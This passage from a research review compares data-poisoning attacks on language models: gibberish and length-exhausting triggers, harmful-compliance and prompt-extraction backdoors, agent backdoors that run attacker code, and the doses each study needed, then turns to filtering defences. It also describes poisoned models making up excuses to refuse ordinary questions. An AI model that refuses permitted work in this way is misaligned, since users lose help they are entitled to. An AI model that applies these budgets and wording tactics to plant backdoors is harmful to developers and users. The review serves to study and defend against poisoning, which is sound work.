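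Every version ran three times, so the difference between 100 and 250 documents is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is less certain, because an average can hide large differences between answers. If nine answers in ten were normal and the tenth had a perplexity 2,000 points higher, the average would rise by 200. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the share of answers above a fixed perplexity.

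Souly and colleagues also tested the models after pretraining but before the post-training that turns them into assistants, and they report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training. The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence about pretrained models but much weaker evidence about finished chatbots.

The two studies roughly agree on the dose if it is measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 poison tokens and worked with 420,000, while Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect with 100,000 and a clear one with 1 million. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the teams used different kinds of documents and tested their models at different stages.

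### Easy to measure, hard to exploit

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is convenient to study. A pretrained model without safety training will usually continue a harmful text, so researchers who plant a backdoor that removes refusals have to finish training the model and teach it to refuse before they can see whether the backdoor works. Gibberish shows up immediately, so the team could follow the attack throughout pretraining. It can also be measured by perplexity, which takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

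Users can spot gibberish just as easily. Someone who asks for a summary of an email and gets random characters won't act on the answer, and will probably try again or complain. After a few complaints, the developer can look for a string that the failed inputs share.

Gibberish limits what most attackers could gain. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its printers, or a government that wants it to repeat a false story about a war, needs the model to write readable text. Zhang and colleagues suggest using gibberish to protect copyright. A publisher could put the trigger on its own web pages, so that a chatbot that looked them up couldn't write anything useful about them. A saboteur could also put the trigger in emails to a company that uses a language model to sort them. In both cases, a year or more could pass between planting the poison and using the trigger.

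Gibberish also seems to need less poison than a behaviour with more obvious uses. Hu and colleagues planted their agent backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts after all post-training. With 0.01%, it worked on at most 1.4%, whereas Zhang and colleagues' gibberish was still clearly present at a tenth of that dose. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues ran each of these doses only once, and their post-training ended with reinforcement learning, which Zhang and colleagues did not use.

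### Useless answers about one subject

Breaking a model's output is more useful to an attacker if the trigger is a name that people type every day. If the trigger is a politician's name, for example, the model fails whenever someone asks it to translate, summarise or answer questions about a text that mentions that politician.

Wan and colleagues tested this with Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks that anyone can contribute to. They used 756 tasks for training and 119 tasks of different kinds for testing. They poisoned between 2 and 72 of the training tasks, usually with 5 to 20 examples each, and fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on the poisoned data.

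The poisoned answers were of two kinds, a random word or the trigger phrase itself. In one example, the input mentions James Bond and includes a question about how often a Chopin society in Warsaw awards a prize, and the answer given is "James Bond". This is dirty-label poison, because the answer is wrong for the input.

For each test task, the team measured how much the score fell when they inserted the trigger. Depending on the task, the score was either the percentage of exactly correct answers or ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order. Models that learned to repeat the trigger lost 39.3 points on average, and those that learned to answer with a random word lost 20.0. On question-rewriting tasks, the loss was almost 70 points. Without the trigger, a poisoned model scored 47.4, slightly better than the unpoisoned model's 46.2.

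To the researchers' surprise, the poisoned models often didn't repeat the trigger as they had been trained to. Many answers were empty or a single character, and the average length was 2 characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. The attack made the answers useless, but the attacker would not have controlled their content.

The effect of poisoning depended heavily on the number of poisoned tasks. The table shows the results when Wan and colleagues divided 756 poisoned examples among different numbers of tasks.

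| Poisoned tasks | Fall in score when the trigger was present |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 points, depending on the run |

Even the unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points, because the team inserted the trigger by replacing names in the input and left the reference answers unchanged. If "James Bond" replaced a scientist's name, an answer that was correct for the altered text could be marked wrong.

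The likely reason for this pattern is that a model can learn poison in two tasks as a quirk of those tasks. If the same phrase leads to the same strange answer in 36 tasks, the phrase is the only thing those tasks have in common. An attacker therefore does more damage by poisoning a few examples in many datasets than many examples in one. Five poisoned examples per task lowered scores by 38.8 points on average, almost as much as larger numbers of examples did.

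This attack did somewhat less damage to larger models. The 770-million-weight model lost 36.9 points, while the 11-billion-weight model lost 25.0. In Wan and colleagues' sentiment experiments, by contrast, the smallest model had been the hardest to poison. Larger models are therefore not necessarily easier to poison, even when the same team uses a similar method.

In *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023) attacked several text-generation tasks with a range of triggers. They report successful attacks with as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, which would be 520 examples in a dataset the size of Alpaca. They also propose new measures of success and stealth for generated text, because a summary or a story has no single correct label.

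Stealth is especially hard to compare between studies because researchers use the word differently. Fendley and colleagues separate the stealth of the poisoned data, meaning how well it escapes notice by people or software, from the stealth of the poisoned model. They note that other researchers use the word to mean normal performance without the trigger, a small poison budget or correct labels. In Wan and colleagues' attack, the model performs normally without the trigger but the training examples are plainly wrong, so the attack is stealthy in one of these senses but not in another.

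### Output that runs to the limit

A model normally stops writing when it generates a token that marks the end of its answer. Otherwise, it continues until it reaches the provider's limit. Long answers take more time and computing power, so an attacker who can prevent the model from stopping can slow a service down and raise its costs.

Asking a model for a very long answer has limited effect on output length. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave seven models 125 requests for very long output, such as repeating a word or counting up to thousands. Each model's answers averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues suspected that the models had learned how long an answer should be from fine-tuning examples, which are much shorter than many pretraining documents.

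They tested this idea through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which required at least ten examples. Nine were ordinary, and the tenth paired a request to repeat something many times with an answer that filled the model's output limit of 16,384 tokens. This cost under $1. The table shows the average answer length for 100 new requests to repeat something, and GPT-4's rating of the models' answers to one set of ordinary requests.

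| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Answer length (tokens) | Quality of ordinary answers (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10 ordinary | 489 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9 ordinary, 1 poisoned | 16,384 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 ordinary | 584 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 ordinary, 1 poisoned | 16,384 | 9.7 |

The poisoned models repeated whatever word the request contained, regardless of how many times they were told to. They had learned a general tendency to repeat without stopping.

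One example can teach this because the model can already repeat a word. Training only has to make it less likely to stop, and a 16,384-token answer shows it continuing at thousands of points where it could have stopped. The poisoned example is also a much larger share of the text than of the example count. It is one of ten examples, but if the other nine averaged 300 tokens, it would contain about 86% of all the text (16,384 ÷ 19,084). The team also trained the model on all ten examples five times.

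Other kinds of long answer were harder to teach. A single example of counting worked when the test repeated the training request exactly, but the model sometimes stopped early if the researchers changed the number. A single example of a long article or a long program failed even on the training request, producing answers of about 1,430 and 160 tokens respectively. Both formats still failed when three or five of ten examples were poisoned. Gao and colleagues conclude that text with a regular pattern is more likely to work, which fits the explanation that the model is extending a skill it already has.

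The attack is cheap, but the practical threat is narrow. The poisoned model gives long answers when someone asks for repetition, so the attacker has to keep sending it such requests. As with other attacks through a fine-tuning service, only the customised copy changes, and the provider's length limit still cuts off the answer. Gao and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a customised model in OpenAI's GPT store and then sends it these requests.

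The experiment used July and August 2024 versions of the two models, which newer models have since replaced, so it does not show that today's fine-tuning services would accept the same example. A provider could reject examples that repeat one word thousands of times, or set a lower output limit for customised models.

An attacker who controls the training process has more options, although the attack is then no longer black-box. Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of Alpaca with examples that included a trigger and had no end marker. Removing the marker from ordinary answers had almost no effect on three of the four open models they tested. When the answers were also short repetitions, the trigger produced answers averaging about 4,200 to 9,600 tokens. Adding a training goal that penalised the end marker raised the average to between 13,658 tokens and the maximum of 16,384.

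The same researchers also attacked AI agents, which use tools as well as write text. After training on data in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger and a program that never finishes, two Llama 2 models wrote such a program in 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. Their ability to write working programs hardly changed. A short output can therefore delay an agent as much as an endless one, and a limit on the number of tokens would not prevent the delay.

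### Needless refusals and unwanted brand names

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes attacks that make a model's answers less helpful but leave them fluent, so the damage is less obvious than gibberish or endless repetition. The method, AutoPoison, works like the one Yan and colleagues used to slant answers about Joe Biden, but it uses ordinary requests on any subject. The attacker has another language model either explain why it cannot answer the requests or answer them and mention a certain brand.

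The researchers started with 52,000 requests and GPT-4's answers to them. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write poisoned answers for between 1% and 10% of the requests (520 to 5,200 examples), then fine-tuned Meta's OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights on the resulting data. They tested the models on 15,011 human-written requests from Dolly. The attack used no trigger, so it could affect any user.

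In the refusal attack, the models learned to make up new excuses for not answering. One poisoned model declined to name the largest US state, saying it lacked "real-time information". In another response, a model declined to help with a broken air conditioner, saying it had no access to the appliance. Neither question was in the training data. An unpoisoned model could answer both, but a user who knows that chatbots have limits might well believe the excuses.

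The study counted only refusals that gave a reason, as judged by GPT-3.5-turbo. For comparison, the team poisoned other models with a single stock refusal they wrote themselves. The more of these examples they added, the fewer refusals with reasons the models gave. Models trained on AutoPoison's varied refusals also refused new requests, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour fastest.

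The change barely affected scores on the usual measures of text quality. The table shows the results for the largest OPT model with 10% of its data poisoned. Coherence measures how closely an answer relates to the request. MAUVE compares the model's answers as a group with reference answers, and a higher score means they are more alike.

| | No poison | Stock refusal | AutoPoison refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
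| Perplexity | 2.55 | 2.98 | 2.88 |
| Coherence | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MAUVE | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

A refusal that mentions the subject of the question is fluent and relevant, so it scores well on all three measures. The poisoned training answers even had a lower average perplexity (3.68) than the original ones (3.90).

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* also reports that poisoning did little harm to the 1.3-billion-weight model on standard tests, but those tests could hardly have detected any. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the poisoned model averaged 25.36% and the unpoisoned one 25.39%, about the same as random guessing. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, the poisoned model scored 2.14 and the unpoisoned one 2.03. The unpoisoned model's score was already so low that refusing to answer could hardly have reduced it.

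GPT-4 gave refusals of the kind used as poison an average rating of 4.36, compared with 8.07 for normal answers. A capable model that began to refuse ordinary questions would probably lose more on such a test than the small OPT model did.

In the other attack, the models learned to mention McDonald's. They did so in a larger share of answers as the dose of poisoned data grew, and larger OPT models were more susceptible. Llama-7B responded much like the largest OPT model at doses up to 5%, while the newer Llama-2-7B was more resistant. The attack also worked with an invented brand, which had the strongest effect of the names tested, and with a link to a video, which the model copied exactly.

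Some mentions were harmless, such as a suggestion for a McDonald's-themed dinner party. Others made the answer wrong, as when a model listed McDonald's first among Sweden's most famous companies. The mentions could also be unfavourable. When asked for an unpopular opinion, one model replied that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. The poison had trained the model to mention McDonald's but not to praise it, so an advertiser who wanted praise would have to ask for it when generating the poison.

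The study calls both attacks clean-label because the planted answers are grammatical and make sense. This is a looser standard than requiring a film review to have the correct label. A checker who read a refusal to name the largest US state would know it was a bad answer, but someone skimming thousands of examples might mistake it for ordinary caution.

### Can poison make a model worse for everyone?

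The refusal attack lowered quality without a trigger, but only when poison made up a large share of the fine-tuning set. The *Phantom Transfer* datasets also lowered test scores on ordinary questions, but the attacker supplied nearly all the training examples. Neither result shows that a stranger who posts text on the web could make a commercial model worse in general.

No one seems to have published a demonstration of such an attack on pretraining at a realistic budget. Zhang and colleagues' results provide some evidence against its working. At the highest dose, their models learned from about 100 million poison tokens, many of them random characters, and still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The test is imperfect because the trigger always preceded the random characters, so the models could learn to keep them separate from other text. Gibberish without a trigger might do more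 harm to ordinary answers.

But unlike a backdoor tied to a made-up string, an attack on every answer would also have to outweigh the billions of examples of normal writing that the model learns from. To account for even 0.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3, the attacker would need about 3.5 million documents the length of Souly and colleagues'.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how harm grows with the dose, which is the share of training tokens that are poisoned. The researchers trained models similar to OLMo on web text mixed with gibberish or with text that switches language, and measured the effect of different doses at several points in training. The relationship between dose and effect changed during training and depended on model size, so a dose that harms a small or partly trained model may have a different effect on a large, fully trained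 one. These results could help estimate how much poison an attack would need, but they don't show that an outsider could place that much in a commercial dataset.

Poison Fountain depends on this kind of general damage. Its errors vary from page to page, which at least makes them harder to find and delete than 250 documents that share a trigger.

A general loss of quality would be visible to the developer too, because developers test models repeatedly during training. A sudden fall in scores would give them a reason to stop, go back to an earlier copy and examine the data. The attack would still waste the developer's time and money, which may satisfy an attacker who opposes AI, but users might never see the damaged model. Needless refusals could be harder to catch, because developers train assistants to refuse some requests and may mistake a few extra refusals for a side effect of their own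 safety training.

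## How do the attacker's costs and success rates compare across the three effects?

Among attacks on pretraining data, making a model write gibberish after a trigger has worked with the least poison. Changing a fact or a preference seems to take more, but researchers have measured these effects so differently that most comparisons are rough. The table shows the smallest amount of poison that produced a result in each of the main studies, or the amount its authors highlight.

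| Effect | Study | Training stage | Model | Budget (count, share) | What counts as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | Xu and colleagues, 2021 | Full training | Translation system | 2,048 sentence pairs, 0.007% ‡ | The planted translation appears | 53.0% |
| Meaning | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 604 million to 7 billion weights | 100 million tokens, 0.1% † | The planted answer is the more probable one | Consistent rise over clean models |
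| Sentiment | Wallace and colleagues, 2020 | Fine-tuning | RoBERTa classifier | 50 examples, 0.07% | A negative sentence is classified as positive | 100% |
| Sentiment | Wallace and colleagues, 2020 | Fine-tuning | Small text generator | 150 concealed examples, 0.3% | The continuation is negative | Nearly 20% |
| Sentiment | Wan and colleagues, 2023 | Instruction tuning | T5, 3 billion weights | 100 clean-label examples, 2% ‡ | A negative text is labelled positive | 55.6% |
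| Sentiment | Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Instruction tuning | Chatbot | 52 examples, 0.1% | An answer about Joe Biden is negative | 40%, up from 0% |
| Sentiment | Graf and colleagues, 2026 | Pretraining | 1.3 billion weights | 520,000 tokens, 0.001% † | The favoured brand is the more probable one | 63.7%, against 52.5% for a clean model |
| Sentiment | Draganov and colleagues, 2026 | Fine-tuning | Gemma-3 | 5,000 examples, 100% | The model names the target as its favourite | Over 50% |
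| Quality | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 604 million to 7 billion weights | 1 million tokens, 0.001% ‡ | Perplexity is above 100 | Clear rise over clean models |
| Quality | Souly and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion weights | 250 documents, 0.00016% to 0.0035% ‡ | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | Rise of over 200 |
| Quality | Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Fine-tuning service | GPT-4o | 1 example, 10% † | Length of the answer | The 16,384-token limit |

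† The researchers tried no smaller dose in this experiment, so a smaller one might also work.
‡ The researchers tried smaller doses and found a weaker effect or none.
Unmarked budgets worked but are not necessarily minimums.

Even the doses marked ‡ are only approximate thresholds. Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between, so the minimum for their attack could be anywhere in that range.

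The pretraining rows also cover models at different stages of training. Zhang and colleagues' results are for finished assistants, while those of Souly and colleagues and of Graf and colleagues are for models that had only been pretrained.

### Converting counts into shares

The amount of poisoned data looks very different as a document count than as a share of the training data. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up only 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model.

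Before their paper, researchers often assumed that an attacker could control 0.1% of the pretraining data. In the same dataset, that would be:

260,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 260,000,000 tokens

260,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

That is about 620 times as many documents as the attack needed. In a dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, 250 documents would account for about one token in 14 million.

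Fine-tuning studies tend to report small numbers of poisoned examples that make up a large share of the training data. Wan and colleagues' study used fewer poisoned examples (100) than Souly and colleagues' used documents (250), but its 100 examples made up about 2% of some 5,000 training examples. The model also went through the whole set ten times, so it trained on poisoned examples 1,000 times in total. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, by contrast, the reported number is how many poisoned documents the model saw.

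Documents also vary in length, so counting them is an imprecise way to measure dose. The lowest dose that Hu and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in an AI agent was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. But these made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, an average of about 200 per document. Measured in tokens, the two doses were nearly the same. Souly and colleagues did not compare short documents with long ones, so their "near-constant number" of documents could instead be a near-constant amount of text.

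### Why a higher percentage need not mean a stronger attack

The last column of the table can't be used to rank the attacks, because the criteria measure different things. In a hypothetical example, a poisoned model answers a certain question with the false answer 3% of the time, the true answer 2% of the time and something vaguer otherwise.

| Criterion | Result for this question |
| --- | --- |
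| The false answer is more probable than the true one | Success |
| The model writes the false answer in one attempt | 3% |
| The model writes the false answer at least once in 32 attempts | 62% |

Zhang and colleagues used the first criterion for false beliefs, and Hu and colleagues used the third for their agent. If 100 questions all gave the same results as this one, the same model would score 100%, 3% or 62%, depending on the criterion.

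Real models also show a gap between preferring an answer and writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models were trained on preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned to teach a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. The researchers compared the probabilities of the answers marked better and worse, then had the models write answers to new prompts. The poison affected both measures, but the learned preference carried over only partly to what the models wrote.

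Attacks also start from different baselines. A clean model hardly ever writes gibberish, so nearly all the gibberish from a poisoned model is due to the poison. When a test has only two possible answers, a clean model will often give the attacker's answer anyway. Graf and colleagues' 63.7% is therefore a much smaller change than Yan and colleagues' 40%, which started from zero.

Souly and colleagues report an average rise in perplexity, which can't be compared with a percentage. A comparison would need a common measure, such as the share of answers that a user would notice had changed.

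### Comparisons within one study

Comparisons are more reliable when the same team tests the attacks on the same models, as Zhang and colleagues did with four attacks. Each attack poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and was followed by the same clean post-training. The attacks targeted gibberish, false beliefs, compliance with harmful requests, and context extraction, in which a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt. An attacker could use context extraction to steal a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot.

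The gibberish attack worked best, and harmful compliance was the only attack that did not measurably survive post-training. In the context extraction test, the researchers had each model answer ten times and kept the answer that leaked the most. By this measure, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters revealed more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack.

The order may reflect how complex each behaviour is. A model can produce random characters without understanding the question, and copying a prompt is nearly as simple. But post-training also counteracted some attacks more than others. Safety training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but doesn't teach it how to respond to a made-up string. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

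Wallace and colleagues' sentiment poison affected a classifier more strongly than a text generator, although 50 poisoned examples made up a similar share of the training data in both cases (0.07% and 0.1%). Dilution therefore doesn't explain the weaker effect on the generator, but differences between the two models might.

The wording of the poison can matter as much as the amount. Hu and colleagues trained their models on equal amounts of two kinds of document. One kind was sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger, and the other was ordinary prose, like technical documentation, that stated the connection between the trigger and the planted action as a fact. The trigger was either a rare string or a company's name in a file path. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model carried out the planted action at least once in 32 attempts, after all post-training.

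| Trigger | Sample conversations | Statements of fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare string | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Company name in a file path | 3.2% | 92.7% |

The budget was 0.1% in all four cases, but the success rate ranged from zero to over 90%. A table of minimum budgets therefore partly reflects how well each team wrote its poison. The top figure, 92.7%, is also high partly because a prompt counts as a success if the model carries out the action in any of 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a model could reach that figure by carrying out the action in only about 8% of attempts (1 − 0.073^(1/32) ≈ 0.08).

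*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) made the broadest comparison at a single stage of training, testing two types of attack on preference data across eight scenarios and 22 models. The size of the effect had a log-linear relationship with the poison ratio, meaning that plotting one of the two on a logarithmic scale gives a straight line. The effect also spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data.

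If the dataset stays the same size, doubling the share of poisoned examples also doubles their number, so a relationship between attack success and the share doesn't show that the share is what matters. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training, including *PoisonBench*, did not test how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

### Does the count or the share decide?

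Testing whether clean data dilutes the poison requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the poison the same. Souly and colleagues' main experiment also changed the model size, with larger models training on more text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. But other runs used half and double the usual amount of text, varying the clean data fourfold without changing the model, and 250 poisoned documents worked every time.

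Souly and colleagues then tried to teach a model a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose makers published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, although the runs with lower shares had also seen much more clean text.

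In another test, they trained copies of Pythia on poisoned examples, starting from points about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through its original training. All three copies learned the behaviour after four batches of pure poison, so earlier training on more clean text did not protect the model. Those four batches contained about 4,100 examples (1,024 each), far more than 250.

The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when more of each batch was poisoned. The model adjusts its weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data. If so, the attack's success depends more on the number of batches containing poison than on the total number of poisoned examples. These two numbers would be almost the same for an outsider whose pages end up scattered through a huge dataset.

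The widest test was in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. They fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Solving the equation for a success rate of 50% gives the following values.

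| Fine-tuning examples | Poisoned examples needed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |
| 2.1 million (as for Olmo 3) | 22 | 0.001% |

A hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about three. The last row goes well beyond the range tested and is only an illustration. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, and this one cannot give a success rate above 86%. For Pythia, their best fit did not include dataset size.

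The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered more than the size of the dataset. Lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An outsider can't see this setting, so an attacker may not know the number needed in advance, even though it is nearly constant across dataset sizes.

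Draganov and colleagues got a different result for sentiment. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 on a mix of clean answers and answers from a teacher model that had been told to love Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Doubling the number of poisoned answers while keeping their share at 40% made no difference, so the attack's success seems to depend on the share in this case. The 2,000 poisoned answers had probably not already produced the maximum effect, because mixing in clean data had weakened the attack.

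This evidence is thinner than Souly and colleagues' result. It covers a twofold change instead of a hundredfold one, for one target, and computing costs limited how far the team could test whether differences between runs were due to chance. It is still a direct counterexample to the idea that only the number of poisoned examples matters.

### Why sentiment might behave differently

The most plausible explanation is that clean text competes with poisoned text, except when the poison relies on a made-up trigger that clean text doesn't contain. A general preference has no such trigger, so clean answers may pull the model back towards its usual opinions. If so, the attack's success would depend on the ratio of poisoned to clean answers.

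No one has tested this explanation directly by planting the same opinion with and without a trigger and varying the clean data. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is consistent with it. Their datasets included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. These were the clean examples most likely to compete with the poison, and the team always used as many of them as poisoned examples. The hundredfold increase was entirely in harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data barely dilutes poison, but it didn't test a hundredfold increase in refusals.

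In Xu and colleagues' translation attacks, correct translations competed with poisoned ones, so attackers needed more poison, although the ratio between the two did not fully explain the results.

If competition also matters for facts and opinions in chatbots, the relevant figure would be the poisoned share of text about the subject, not of the whole dataset. If 1,000 pages in a dataset discuss a little-known printer, 250 added poisoned pages would make up a fifth of the pages about it. The same 250 would be a tiny fraction of the millions of pages about a president. If the developer doubled the dataset by crawling more of the web, the number of ordinary pages about the printer would probably grow too, so the attacker would need more poisoned pages to maintain the same share.

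Another possibility is that Draganov and colleagues' poison is weak. Souly and colleagues' examples showed the planted behaviour openly, whereas a two-word answer about temperature carries at most a faint trace of a love for Catholicism. A model might need such traces in most of its data before they affect its behaviour. This would explain why answers to open-ended prompts had a stronger effect, and why adding poisoned answers to narrow questions worked better than adding clean ones. But the second result also fits the competition explanation, since the poisoned answers replaced clean ones.

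An experiment with openly slanted answers could help to separate the two explanations. It could mix Yan and colleagues' 52 examples about Joe Biden into 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 clean ones. If the slant stayed equally strong, the weakness of the hidden poison would better explain Draganov and colleagues' result. Researchers could then repeat the test with more clean answers about Biden, which should reduce the slant if competition matters.

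### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. They fine-tuned fully trained models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Other studies only partly support their conclusion.

| Study | Attack | What happened as models grew |
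| --- | --- | --- |
| Bowen and colleagues | Poisoned fine-tuning | Susceptibility increased |
| Wan and colleagues | Sentiment, clean-label | Error rate rose from 24.8% (770 million weights) to 55.6% (3 billion) |
| Wan and colleagues | Useless answers | Loss in score fell from 36.9 points (770 million) to 25.0 (11 billion) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Context extraction | Leakage increased |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, false beliefs, harmful compliance | No clear pattern |
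| Fu and colleagues | Poisoned preferences | The pattern differed between model families |
| Draganov and colleagues | Hidden preference for a public figure | More of the 30 figures gained (4 to 27 billion) |

Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor was also more effective in larger models. The usual explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, useful or malicious. Wan and colleagues add that larger models are better at applying what they learn in one task to another, which helps the poison affect tasks the attacker didn't poison.

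The exceptions may have different causes. Zhang and colleagues trained all five sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, and suggest that this may have been too little training for a pattern to appear. In Wan and colleagues' results for useless answers, the largest model was the most resistant, and undertraining can't explain that because the model had been fully pretrained.

In practice, developers increase model and dataset size together. Souly and colleagues found that the same 250 documents worked as both grew. They combine this with Bowen and colleagues' finding to argue that future models will be increasingly susceptible, but their own results show a constant effect. Their largest model also had only 13 billion weights, and no published experiment has repeated the test from scratch at the scale of a leading commercial model. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that size protects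 a model, but too mixed to show that bigger models are generally easier to poison.

### Costs beyond writing the text

Writing the poison is the easiest part of most of these attacks. A language model can produce 250 documents in minutes, and even 155,000 for the price of the computing. Getting the text into the training data is much harder. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate for web comments, placing 155,000 documents would mean trying to comment on about 120 million pages, compared with about 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Whether one person with some software can carry out an attack could therefore depend on whether success requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data.

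The attacker also can't confirm how much poison got through. Posting more copies may not help, because documents written for the same attack resemble one another, and a filter that removes one may remove them all. If each page succeeded or failed independently, the uncertainty would be a small problem, since trying about 213,000 pages instead of 192,000 would give roughly a 95% chance of placing at least 250 documents.

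Testing the poison adds to the attacker's costs. A customer of a fine-tuning service can adjust the poison and try again cheaply, but an attacker on the open web gets one attempt per training run and may never learn why it failed. To test the poison beforehand, the attacker would have to pretrain a surrogate model, which costs far more than posting the comments, and results on a small surrogate may not hold for a larger model. In Wan and colleagues' clean-label test, the attack failed three times out of four on the 770-million-weight model but worked more often than not on the 3-billion-weight one.

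Delay hinders the three effects to different degrees. Developers collect the data, train the model and test it before releasing it, so text planted today might not reach users for a year or more. That delay makes poisoning useless for spreading a rumour in the last week of an election, and it is a nuisance for a company promoting a product that may be out of date by then. It matters less for a false claim about history. It also matters less for a backdoor like Hu and colleagues', in which the model learns to run a program from an address the attacker controls, because the attacker can change the program long after training.

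Backdoors with a made-up trigger also require the attacker to get the trigger into the model's input, which takes extra work and creates another chance of being caught. Poison that favours a brand doesn't need this step, so gibberish attacks aren't necessarily easier overall, even though they need a smaller budget.

The risk of exposure also depends on the effect. A slanted recommendation is harder to notice than gibberish, but easier to link to an attacker because it points towards whoever profits from it. Public archives such as Common Crawl keep dated copies of the pages they collect. If investigators later learn what to search for, they may be able to trace the poison to a website or a set of accounts, even if the attacker has deleted the originals.

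## Can poisoned text be filtered out before training?

Developers can remove poison that looks unlike ordinary text, such as strings of random characters, without losing much clean data. Fluent text that makes a false claim or favours a product is much harder to remove, and one team built poisoned fine-tuning data that got past nearly every filter the team tried. Filtering costs less than retraining a poisoned model, but every filter also discards some clean text, and developers usually don't know what an attacker planted or whether there was an attack.

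### Checking where text came from

Some defences check a text's origin rather than its content. The simplest is the checksum, or hash, which some image datasets now publish for each file. Discarding every file that no longer matches its checksum stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also discards pages that changed for harmless reasons, such as a corrected spelling. The check does not catch text that an attacker had already poisoned when the dataset's publisher computed the checksum, such as a comment planted in the stored copy of a web page.

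Randomised snapshots defend against attackers who time a Wikipedia edit to the site's copying schedule. If Wikipedia's software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit that survived for five minutes would have about one chance in 288 of getting into the copy (5 ÷ 1,440 minutes). This discards no clean text, but bad edits that last for hours would still get through. Also leaving out edits less than an hour old would exclude roughly two-thirds of the edits that volunteers later reverted in Carlini and colleagues' records.

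Comments on other people's pages need different controls, because the page's owner is honest. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comment sections or filter them separately, treat pages that accept comments without a login as riskier, and compare successive crawls of a page to find newly added comments. Website owners could also require logins and limit how fast one user can post. Graf and colleagues do not test any of these measures. Removing all comments would certainly discard some useful training data, since they contain a lot of informal writing and answers to unusual questions.

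Existing filters are a poor substitute for detecting the poison itself. Of the pages on which Graf and colleagues' planted comments survived conversion to plain text, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and symbols. The language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together the filters removed about 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of such pages when the original comments were in place, so the pages were being rejected for poor quality and the poison made little difference.

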